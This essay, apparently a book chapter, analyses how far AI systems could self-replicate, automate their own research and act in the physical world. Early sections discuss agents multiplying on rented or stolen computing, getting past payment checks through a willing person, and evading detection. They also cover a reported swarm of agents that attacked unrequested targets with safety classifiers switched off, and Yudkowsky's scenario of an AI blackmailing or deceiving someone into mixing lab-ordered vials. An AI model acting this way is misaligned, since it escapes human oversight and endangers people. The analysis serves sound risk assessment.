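Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one. An open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, needs 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 20 of them can hold the weights, and 24 leave some memory for running the model. Renting the 24 costs $60 an hour, or $43,200 for thirty days, about the price of 68 average freelance projects. The training cluster costs more than 400 times as much per hour.

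One set of chips can also serve many sessions at once, which further lowers the cost per working copy. A smaller model needs fewer chips. An agent could also avoid renting machines by paying a company a few dollars per million tokens for access to its model.

This lets copies multiply without becoming more capable. Suppose, optimistically, that each copy earns enough in a month to pay for itself and one more. One copy would become 1,024 in ten months. They could do a thousand jobs at once or divide up a large one, but if the first copy lacks the skill for a task, so do all the others. They would also compete with one another for clients, which is likely to slow the doubling long before the tenth month.

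An AI that spreads copies of itself gains resources. It gains capability only on tasks where having many workers helps, as it did in the Fermat proof, or if the copies eventually pool enough money and chips to train a better AI. This limit matters less to someone worried about cyberattacks than to someone worried about recursive self-improvement, because a thousand copies can still do a great deal of damage.

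### Who would notice

The chance of detection depends heavily on how much computing power the agent wants. Many cloud companies will rent a few chips to a customer with a working payment card, but none will rent out 10,000 linked chips for six months that way. Few companies have that many to spare, and the contract is worth $104 million, so the seller has a strong commercial reason to check who the buyer is and whether it can pay.

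Stealing computing power has a similar limit. Someone who takes over a few idle servers may go unnoticed for a while. Taking over 10,000 H100s would be much harder to hide, because they draw about 7 megawatts before cooling and the theft would interrupt their owner's work. An agent that used a little computing power in each of a thousand places to avoid detection would lose the fast connections that large training runs depend on.

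Payment checks are a weaker barrier than they seem, because they test whether an identity is valid, not who is using it. Passing them was one of the tasks that were hard for models when RepliBench came out, but an agent could ask a willing person to open the account. A company that looks like an ordinary customer, pays its bills and breaks no rules might give a cloud provider no reason to investigate, so small-scale replication could last a long time.

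Copies of one model share its habits, so investigators who learn to recognise one copy may be able to find many. A long project also gives investigators more time. Anthropic took over ten weeks to discover its model's false tip to the police, but the training run in the example lasts almost 25 weeks.

Anthropic took its own evaluations offline with a single decision, but stopping copies on rented machines takes more than that, even once someone notices them. Each provider has to close the copies' accounts, possibly in several countries, while the copies look for new accounts.

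### Amodei's forecast

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI agents could take over computers on a far larger scale. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices under a single controller). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so his prediction is still untested.

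Amodei bases his argument on the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him describing agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group. That swarm did little damage, but he argues that one with the same tendencies and greater abilities could be catastrophic, and abilities are growing fast. In his reply, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to slow down but didn't mention the botnet.

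Some people in the security industry find the danger credible. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks persistent swarms of AI agents could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by breaking into just a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti adds that the agents don't have to be very good, because thousands of mediocre decisions at machine speed could be disruptive enough.

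Others think Amodei has skipped the difficult part. Numa Dhamani of iVerify says taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive, because it consists of many different networks and technologies with no single point of control. She first wants to know what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch of Expel calls the idea far-fetched and complains that Amodei does not show how it would happen.

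The Hugging Face attack may prove little about the power of swarms, because it could have resulted from poor security at OpenAI, which better containment should fix. Sabin notes that the agents were taking a hacking test before release, with their safety classifiers switched off. Amodei anticipated this objection and says that similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This suggests that OpenAI was not uniquely careless, but AI companies in general may still have been, and that would be easier to fix than a sudden growth in the power of swarms.

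Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argues that defenders have a means of control over a swarm of AI agents that they never had over a botnet. Traditional botnets cost little to run because the victims' devices do the work, but a swarm of agents needs a model and chips. If it uses a commercial model, the company that sells access can monitor it and cut it off, and if it uses an open model, somebody has to pay for the computing.

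These limits are real but probably weaker than he suggests. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence says that some attackers moved to open models after meeting Claude's safeguards, so the first limit already fails against sufficiently determined attackers. The second assumes that attackers pay for their chips, but a swarm that is good at hacking might steal them. Hijacked devices also don't all have to run a model. Ordinary malware can spread by itself, and a few agents could direct it from a few servers.

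Such a swarm therefore seems considerably more likely to cause serious damage than to take control of the entire internet, and it could cause that damage without its agents becoming more capable. Amodei's critics and supporters mostly argue about different events. The compromise of a few software providers, as in Madduluri's scenario, would be a disaster, but most of the internet would remain under its owners' control.

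Even a very large botnet would be poorly suited to training a better model. Suppose it included a million ordinary computers, each able to sustain 10¹² FLOP a second. Together they would do 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, a quarter of the rate of the 10,000 H100s. If communication took no time, they could finish the $104 million run in just under two years. But in standard training the machines have to combine their results after every update to the weights. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights come to 200 gigabytes, which takes 27 minutes to send over a fast home connection of one gigabit a second. If each update used 50 million tokens, there would be two million updates, and sending the data for one after another would take about a century.

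Some newer training methods exchange results hundreds of times less often, which could cut the time from a century to months. But these methods generally keep a full copy of the model at each site. The weights alone take up 200 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of a typical home computer, and training needs additional memory beyond that.

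## Automating research inside an AI company: Anthropic's measurements

An AI that works on its successors inside the company that built it can use the company's computers, so it does not have to earn, rent or steal its own. If AI can speed up its own development anywhere, it should be able to do so there.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 defines "AI R&D automation" as the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. AI companies have automated part of their research but have not reached recursive self-improvement, which would require full automation.

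### What Anthropic measured

Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work under human supervision, according to the business publication Inc. Russia. By August, AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the research, but Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

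A share defined this way can jump even if the model improves gradually. Suppose "most" means more than half. If Claude goes from doing 45% of the work on a large group of similar tasks to doing 55%, the whole group starts counting toward the share at once.

Anthropic also asked successive Claude models to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. This measures the running time of one program and depends on how much waste the original contained. Production code usually contains much less. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements in 2025 that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

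Finally, Anthropic looked at its overall progress, or how quickly its models were becoming more capable, and found no sustained doubling of the pace.

### How all three findings can be true

Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part matters to the whole. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

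Suppose optimising code takes 40% of the time on a research project. Making that part 52 times faster makes the whole project 1.65 times faster. Even if the optimisation took no time at all, the project would be only 1.67 times faster. To double the project's speed, the 52-fold speedup would have to apply to work that takes up at least 51% of the original time.

Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's new code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the constraint.

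The 26% figure is also compatible with less than a doubling. Take 100 hours of research, and suppose the shares of research correspond to shares of time. Claude leads 26 of the hours and finishes that work in a fifth of the time. Another 64 hours involve substantial help from AI and take 30% less time, and the last 10 hours are unchanged. The total is

5.2 + 44.8 + 10 = 60 hours

so the research goes about 1.7 times as fast. The time savings are invented, but they show that a company could hand over a quarter of its research and still fall short of doubling its pace.

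METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago may be compatible with Anthropic's own finding, despite the apparent conflict. A company with more chips and staff can improve its models faster without any help from AI, and a recent doubling may not have lasted long enough to count as sustained.

Anthropic produced all three findings about itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. The company sells Claude to programmers, so it has a reason to present Claude as a good researcher. It has also called for a way to slow AI development worldwide, and rapid automation strengthens the case for one. The finding of no sustained doubling is somewhat more credible because it is the least dramatic of the three, but outsiders cannot check it either.

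OpenAI's figures suggest a similar gap between how much work agents do and how much they can do alone. Inc. Russia reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work each day, up from half a day at the start of the year. In September, that work cost about twice the researchers' pay (excluding shares) at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They do well at checking training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

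Six days of agent work are probably worth much less than six days of a researcher's time. When extra work takes the researcher little effort, it makes sense to give agents tasks that nobody would have bothered to do before.

### What happens when computing is fixed

Even unlimited research labour might not speed up progress much, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Athanor's agents, for example, spent most of their time waiting for experiments on small models.

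Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let C be the computing available for experiments, L the research labour from people and AI together, and s the weight on computing. Research output R is then:

R = [s × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ measures how easily labour can replace computing. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing, perhaps because researchers choose their experiments better. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing puts a ceiling on output, however much labour is added. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes C^s × L^(1−s), and output has no ceiling.

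Suppose σ is 0.5, the two inputs have equal weights, and both start at 1. The exponents become −1, so

R = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ C + 0.5 ÷ L)

Output starts at 1. With ten times the labour and the same computing, it rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.82. With unlimited labour, the second term disappears and output is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Adding AI researchers without adding chips can therefore at most double the original output.

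With other elasticities, the same extra labour has very different effects:

| Research labour, with computing fixed | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 1 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Doubling labour gives similar results in the last three columns, so we can't learn much from early experience with AI assistants about which one applies. Even a ceiling can leave room for a large acceleration. With σ at 0.8 and equal weights, the ceiling is 16 times the original output.

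### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from 27 yearly observations of spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with computing (a high σ) should buy much more computing per employee. With σ at 2.58, for example, doubling the price of labour relative to computing would lead a company to use about six times as much computing per employee.

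That was in fact their first estimate, 2.58, which means that labour and computing are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then changed what they counted. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, and those models keep growing. They therefore replaced raw computing with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

number of experiments ∝ research computing ÷ computing used to train the frontier model

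This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The same spending pattern produced both answers, depending on how the price of computing was measured. Over the period, the companies' spending shifted from wages to computing. Each unit of computing was getting cheaper, so they seemed to be substituting it for labor. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, the companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

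Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing at every company, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. It fell below the crucial value of 1, to 0.89, when they calculated computing prices another way.

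A better answer would depend on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth the size of frontier models, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But a fixed advantage does not remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

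There is some evidence that small experiments miss important gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms have made pretraining 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If that estimate is right, a lab that tested ideas only on small models would underrate some of its best ideas.

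### The condition for self-sustaining growth

Even if computing is not a bottleneck and AI can do everything a human researcher does, progress might not accelerate, because the easiest improvements come first.

Doubling the efficiency of AI software lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Progress speeds up only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles that efficiency. This is Bostrom's question about recalcitrance in a form that people can try to measure.

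Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, with twice as many researchers to do it:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Starting from a doubling that takes six months:

| r | Research needed for each new doubling | Time for the first three doublings |
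|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times the last | 6, 12 and 24 months |
| 1 | 2 times the last | 6, 6 and 6 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times the last | 6, 4.2 and 3 months |

If r is 2, the intervals between doublings add up to less than 21 months, no matter how many doublings there are, much as in Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own development. Real progress would hit some limit first. If r is 1, efficiency would still quadruple every year, but the growth rate would stay constant.

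The example assumes that researchers working in parallel don't duplicate one another's work, and that better software only allows more copies to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The paper treats the tasks as complements, so cheap copies cannot make up for a task that no copy can do. Its model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

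### Forethought's case for an acceleration

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson argue that r is probably above 1. They concluded that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown. If that continued after AI had fully automated research, AI systems could become far more advanced within months, even with no new chips.

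Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing available to run models grows 2.5 times. The number of AIs doing research could therefore grow about 25 times a year, compared with about 4% a year for human research effort.

Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They argue that better algorithms have already made experiments and training more efficient, so both could keep getting faster.

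This reply works if researchers keep testing ideas on models of the same ability, since those tests need less computing as algorithms improve. It works less well if the tests have to use models near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make research and training computing more efficient by the same amount, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The disagreement therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

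The estimate of r also depends on what counts as research effort. Eth and Davidson counted people, but AI companies were buying far more chips at the same time, and some of the progress must have come from the extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that can show how much this matters. Staff at leading companies grew two to three times a year, the total stock of chips grew 3.3 times, and researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With staff growth at 2.5 times and those cost shares, total research inputs grew about threefold a year:

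2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3.0

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs gives a rough value for r. Published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining at small scale) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 times (all of AI software) | 2.5 | 2.1 |

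The choice of efficiency estimate matters most, but in the middle row, counting chips alone removes the acceleration. The data are too rough to settle the question.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led from METR, don't assume that AI has replaced human researchers. They ask whether it helps them enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

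r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

Each "response" is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. If any of the three responses is small, the whole loop is weaker.

To apply the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them.

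A gain of 9% per point makes research 2.4 times as productive over ten points, and a gain of 15% makes it 4 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but they find ample evidence that the return has been rising, and their model does not rule out such an acceleration in the near future. Both percentages are rough, partly because engineers may misjudge how much faster the tools make them.

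Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be only two thirds stronger. Both estimates imply that the loop does not sustain itself now, but they have very different implications for the next few years. An increase of two thirds could come after one or two more generations of models. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

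Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, so progress could speed up and then stall. If a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. If training has two stages that cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. A spurt seems most likely in work like Anthropic's training-code task, where the result can be checked by timing the code.

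Progress could also be fast in AI research but slow elsewhere. Models may still need data from people or from real use in fields where answers are harder to check than in mathematics or coding, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. An AI could therefore become superhuman at optimising algorithms while improving much more slowly at running a business.

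But the company's computing supply doesn't stay fixed for long. More capable models bring in more revenue, which the company can spend on chips, experiments and data. This second loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build, but it can relieve a computing shortage that would stop progress if only software improved. It also makes the cause of any acceleration harder to identify, since AI-assisted research and the research budget would grow at the same time.

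Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall. The Decoder reports that the company considered a slowdown caused by energy or chip shortages, but doubted it because no flattening is visible so far. This is weak evidence, because a ceiling can exist long before it is visible. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, for instance, output keeps rising as labour grows, and the ceiling becomes obvious only once labour has grown several times over. Anthropic places itself on a path where people still direct the research and a firm of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more.

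### The AI Security Institute's warning

The AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and the government published the letter the next day. The letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*) drew on three years of the Institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations.

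They wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believe AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, but say they are highly uncertain. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027.

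The main reason to expect faster progress is the feedback loop between AI and AI research. The letter and the primer also allow for slower progress, and Inc. Russia lists three possible causes: too little computing power, too little new training data, and the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results by themselves.

That last problem may explain why people still set the priorities in AI companies and judge which results to pursue. An agent can tell that a program runs 52 times faster, but when a result improves one benchmark and worsens another, someone has to decide what to try next. A wrong decision can waste weeks of computing, so this weakness makes a shortage of chips more limiting.

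De Zoete and Burnikell also worry about research that is only partly automated. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Mistakes that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This concern applies to Anthropic, where human review is now the constraint on new code. The company could work faster by letting Claude review more of it, but would lose some of the protection human review provides.

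Outsiders may learn about such changes late, because companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The Institute plans to propose voluntary standards on monitoring and on openness about automated research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI models for their own research.

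## From text to laboratory work: a trial and an automated laboratory

An agent that speeds up a program can time the result within minutes. Results take longer when the work involves physical materials. In the best-known version of the internet scenario, an AI completes that work in about a week.

Yudkowsky described this version in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which came out in the same year as his alien story. It has four steps:

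1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design molecules that do particular jobs.
2. It emails its designs to commercial laboratories that make such molecules to order and post them. Some advertised a turnaround of 72 hours.
3. It pays, blackmails or deceives someone into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones.

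After that, the AI would have its own fast manufacturing and would no longer have to wait for people. Yudkowsky offered the story only as an illustration. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week, so he expected it to find a better route, or another one if somebody blocked the first. Criticising one route therefore does not refute his general claim, but his story is not evidence of how long a real route would take.

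### The "thinkism" objection

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped found the magazine *Wired*, criticizes a version of the story in which the proteins arrive in two days. His essay *Thinkism*, on his website The Technium, is named for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing papers, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because they depend on the speed of a cell's metabolism.

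Kelly is right that some missing facts have to come from experiments, which take time. But his conclusion that people can relax does not follow, because he does not estimate how many experiments an AI would need. If the experiments took a month, that would still be very fast by the standards of governments.

He was also too pessimistic about what computation can do with data from old experiments. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It had learned from well over 100,000 structures measured over several decades. Part of Yudkowsky's first step has therefore come true, although predicting the shape of a protein is easier than designing several new ones that work together.

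*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that an AI would have to spend time on physical tests, but that this "probably would not be much hindrance to a superintelligence." It assumes the AI would think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, the AI could do 23 years of thinking during a 20-hour experiment. It could use that time to prepare for every result it could foresee, but it would still have to wait 20 hours for the actual result.

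The supplement's best argument is that tiny self-copying factories already exist. Algae run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. This shows that such machines are possible, but not that anyone could design a new kind without many failed attempts. If a new kind did work and doubled once a day, a microgram of it would become a tonne in 40 days, given enough raw material, so the slow part of this route is probably getting the first one to work.

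### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Some of what an experimenter knows is not in any paper. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that we can know more than we can tell.

One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and the turn has to be tighter at lower speeds:

radius of the turn = speed² ÷ (9.8 × tangent of the angle of lean)

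with speed in metres a second and the radius in metres. A cyclist who leans by 5 degrees at 5 metres a second needs a turn with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius has to be about 7 metres. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and reading it teaches nobody to ride.

An engineer could build the same rule into a robot bicycle, so knowledge that is tacit for people need not be tacit for a machine with the right sensors and motors. But many laboratory skills, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy, have no known formula.

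The mail-order scenario avoids this problem by paying commercial laboratories whose staff already know how to make the molecules. The difficulty comes afterwards, if the mixture does nothing and the only person present doesn't know why.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without a teacher in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

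The team randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had internet access with language models blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
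|---|---|---|
| The team's assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The models clearly did not have the large effect that people expected. But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it provides little evidence about smaller effects. Two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

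Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them.

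They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and some harm, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

The trial gives mixed evidence about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including every model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. This means the internet holds some practical skill that text lacks. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with the internet alone.

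### An AI that gives the orders

In the trial, the beginners decided what to ask the models and whether to believe the answers. Hong and colleagues suspect that the beginners often could not recognise a wrong answer. On one core task, participants with models requested materials sooner than the others but were right about as often, because the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Two fifths of the participants with models never showed a model a picture of their work.

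An AI that directed people could instead require a photograph at every stage and have a second model check each instruction. It could also hire experienced technicians rather than students, which would probably make more difference than either of those measures.

In other ways the trial was easier than the scenario. The team provided the building, equipment and supplies, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants did not have to combine the steps into one continuous project. An AI working through strangers would have to arrange all of this, pay for it and explain it. Such an AI could therefore do better or worse than the trial's success rates.

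They are also out of date, because participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The models of late 2026 are much more capable and probably make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, though people still need the skill to carry out correct instructions. No published trial seems to have repeated the test with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

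### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

Robots can do some of the skilled manual work. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of with living cells. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from its brightness.

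Each round worked like this:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions, with 78 different mixtures on each plate and four copies of each mixture.
2. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out.
3. The robots mixed the ingredients, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
4. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round.

The project ran six rounds in six months, the last three in two months. The six rounds used 480 plates and tested 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), attributes 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates to the six rounds, but in the full report those are totals for the whole project.

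The cost of the protein fell from $698 a gram, the best published result, to $422, or by 40%. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields, so we can separate the two causes:

earlier record: $1,676 ÷ 2.4 grams ≈ $698

new mixture: $1,283 ÷ 3.04 grams ≈ $422

A litre became about 23% cheaper and yielded 27% more protein.

### What people still did

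Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the robots' procedures. When GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, people changed the stock solutions to make the robots more precise. They also bought the extra ingredients GPT-5 requested, if a supplier sold them. The $422 result comes from small tubes that people handled by hand.

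People also improved the process, so GPT-5's contribution is uncertain. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA template and prepared the cell extract better. At the same point, the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper that reported the $698 record. Costs then fell and yields rose sharply, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from web access and how much from better extract. The $698 figure also comes from another laboratory's published work, so the comparison doesn't show how well people or ordinary optimisation software would have done with the same robots.

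Before GPT-5 had the paper, it proposed several of the ingredients behind the earlier record, and some of its other suggestions ended up in the best mixtures. Only two of its 480 plates had basic design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake left only two sugars in every reaction. The error rate was low partly because the checking software rejected faulty designs. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as were needed because some would fail the check.

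OpenAI acknowledges that the project covered one protein and one production system and still needed experienced operators. When Smith and colleagues used one of the new mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see on a standard test.

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the project had unusually quick and clear feedback. An experiment on ageing in mice would give none for months or years.

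### Waiting for results

If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, then:

total time = number of rounds × (time for one experiment + time to plan the next)

Suppose an experiment takes three days, planning the next one takes two, and the project needs ten rounds, for a total of 50 days. An AI that plans instantly would cut this to 30 days, but faster thinking couldn't reduce it further because the experiments themselves take that long.

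The formula supports Kelly's objection, but the Ginkgo project shows that biology may not be the main source of delay. The project took six months, although its six rounds of 20-hour incubation add up to only five days if all the plates in a round incubate side by side. Most of the time went on things such as preparing materials, waiting for machines and fixing problems. More equipment and better organisation could shorten much of that, so a better-run laboratory might work far faster and still be well short of any biological limit.

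Running experiments in parallel saves a lot of time when none depends on another's results. A thousand three-day tests would take more than eight years if run one after another, but three days if the laboratory could run them all at once.

With enough equipment, a laboratory can run some dependent experiments in parallel by starting every possible next experiment without waiting for the result that determines which one is needed. Ten rounds take 1,023 experiments and three days if each experiment has two possible results, and about 1.1 billion experiments if each has ten. The method does not work when one experiment needs the physical product of the last. For example, a plant breeder cannot sow the second generation until the first has produced seeds.

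### Better experiments

A clever experimenter needs fewer rounds. Suppose a mixture stops working above some amount of salt, and that amount could be any of a million settings. Testing them in order could take a million experiments. But if each round tests m evenly spaced settings, it narrows the range by a factor of m + 1, so:

number of rounds = log(1,000,000) ÷ log(m + 1)

| Tests in each round | Rounds | Time at three days a round |
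|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 days |
| 9 | 6 | 18 days |
| 99 | 3 | 9 days |
| 999 | 2 | 6 days |

Good design saves far more time here than faster thinking could, and each further gain needs much more equipment. But this example is easy because only one quantity varies. With twenty ingredients and ten possible amounts of each, there are 10²⁰ possible mixtures, and no laboratory can test more than a tiny fraction of them. GPT-5 had to use its knowledge of chemistry to guess which ones were worth trying.

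Noise is a harder problem. To be reasonably sure that one mixture is better than another, an experimenter needs roughly

copies of each mixture = 2 × (2 × variation ÷ difference)²

Early in the Ginkgo project, yields from identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. With 40% variation, confirming a 5% improvement would take 512 copies of each mixture. GPT-5 noticed the problem in the data, but staff had to fix it in the laboratory. After their changes, the typical variation was 17%, and the same comparison would take 93 copies.

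### Simulation

An AI could also replace experiments with calculation. Yudkowsky's chapter contains an example, though he uses it to make a different point. In 1942 Enrico Fermi was building the first nuclear reactor from layers of graphite and uranium. He calculated that it would need between 56 and 57 layers to sustain a chain reaction, so his team did not have to find the right size by trial and error. They stopped at layer 57, and the reactor worked the next day.

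Fermi could do this because he understood the process well and had measured the materials in smaller piles. Biologists rarely have either advantage. Exact quantum calculations are impractical even for table salt, so a cell simulation has to rely on approximations and existing measurements. It will also leave out anything its builders didn't know to include.

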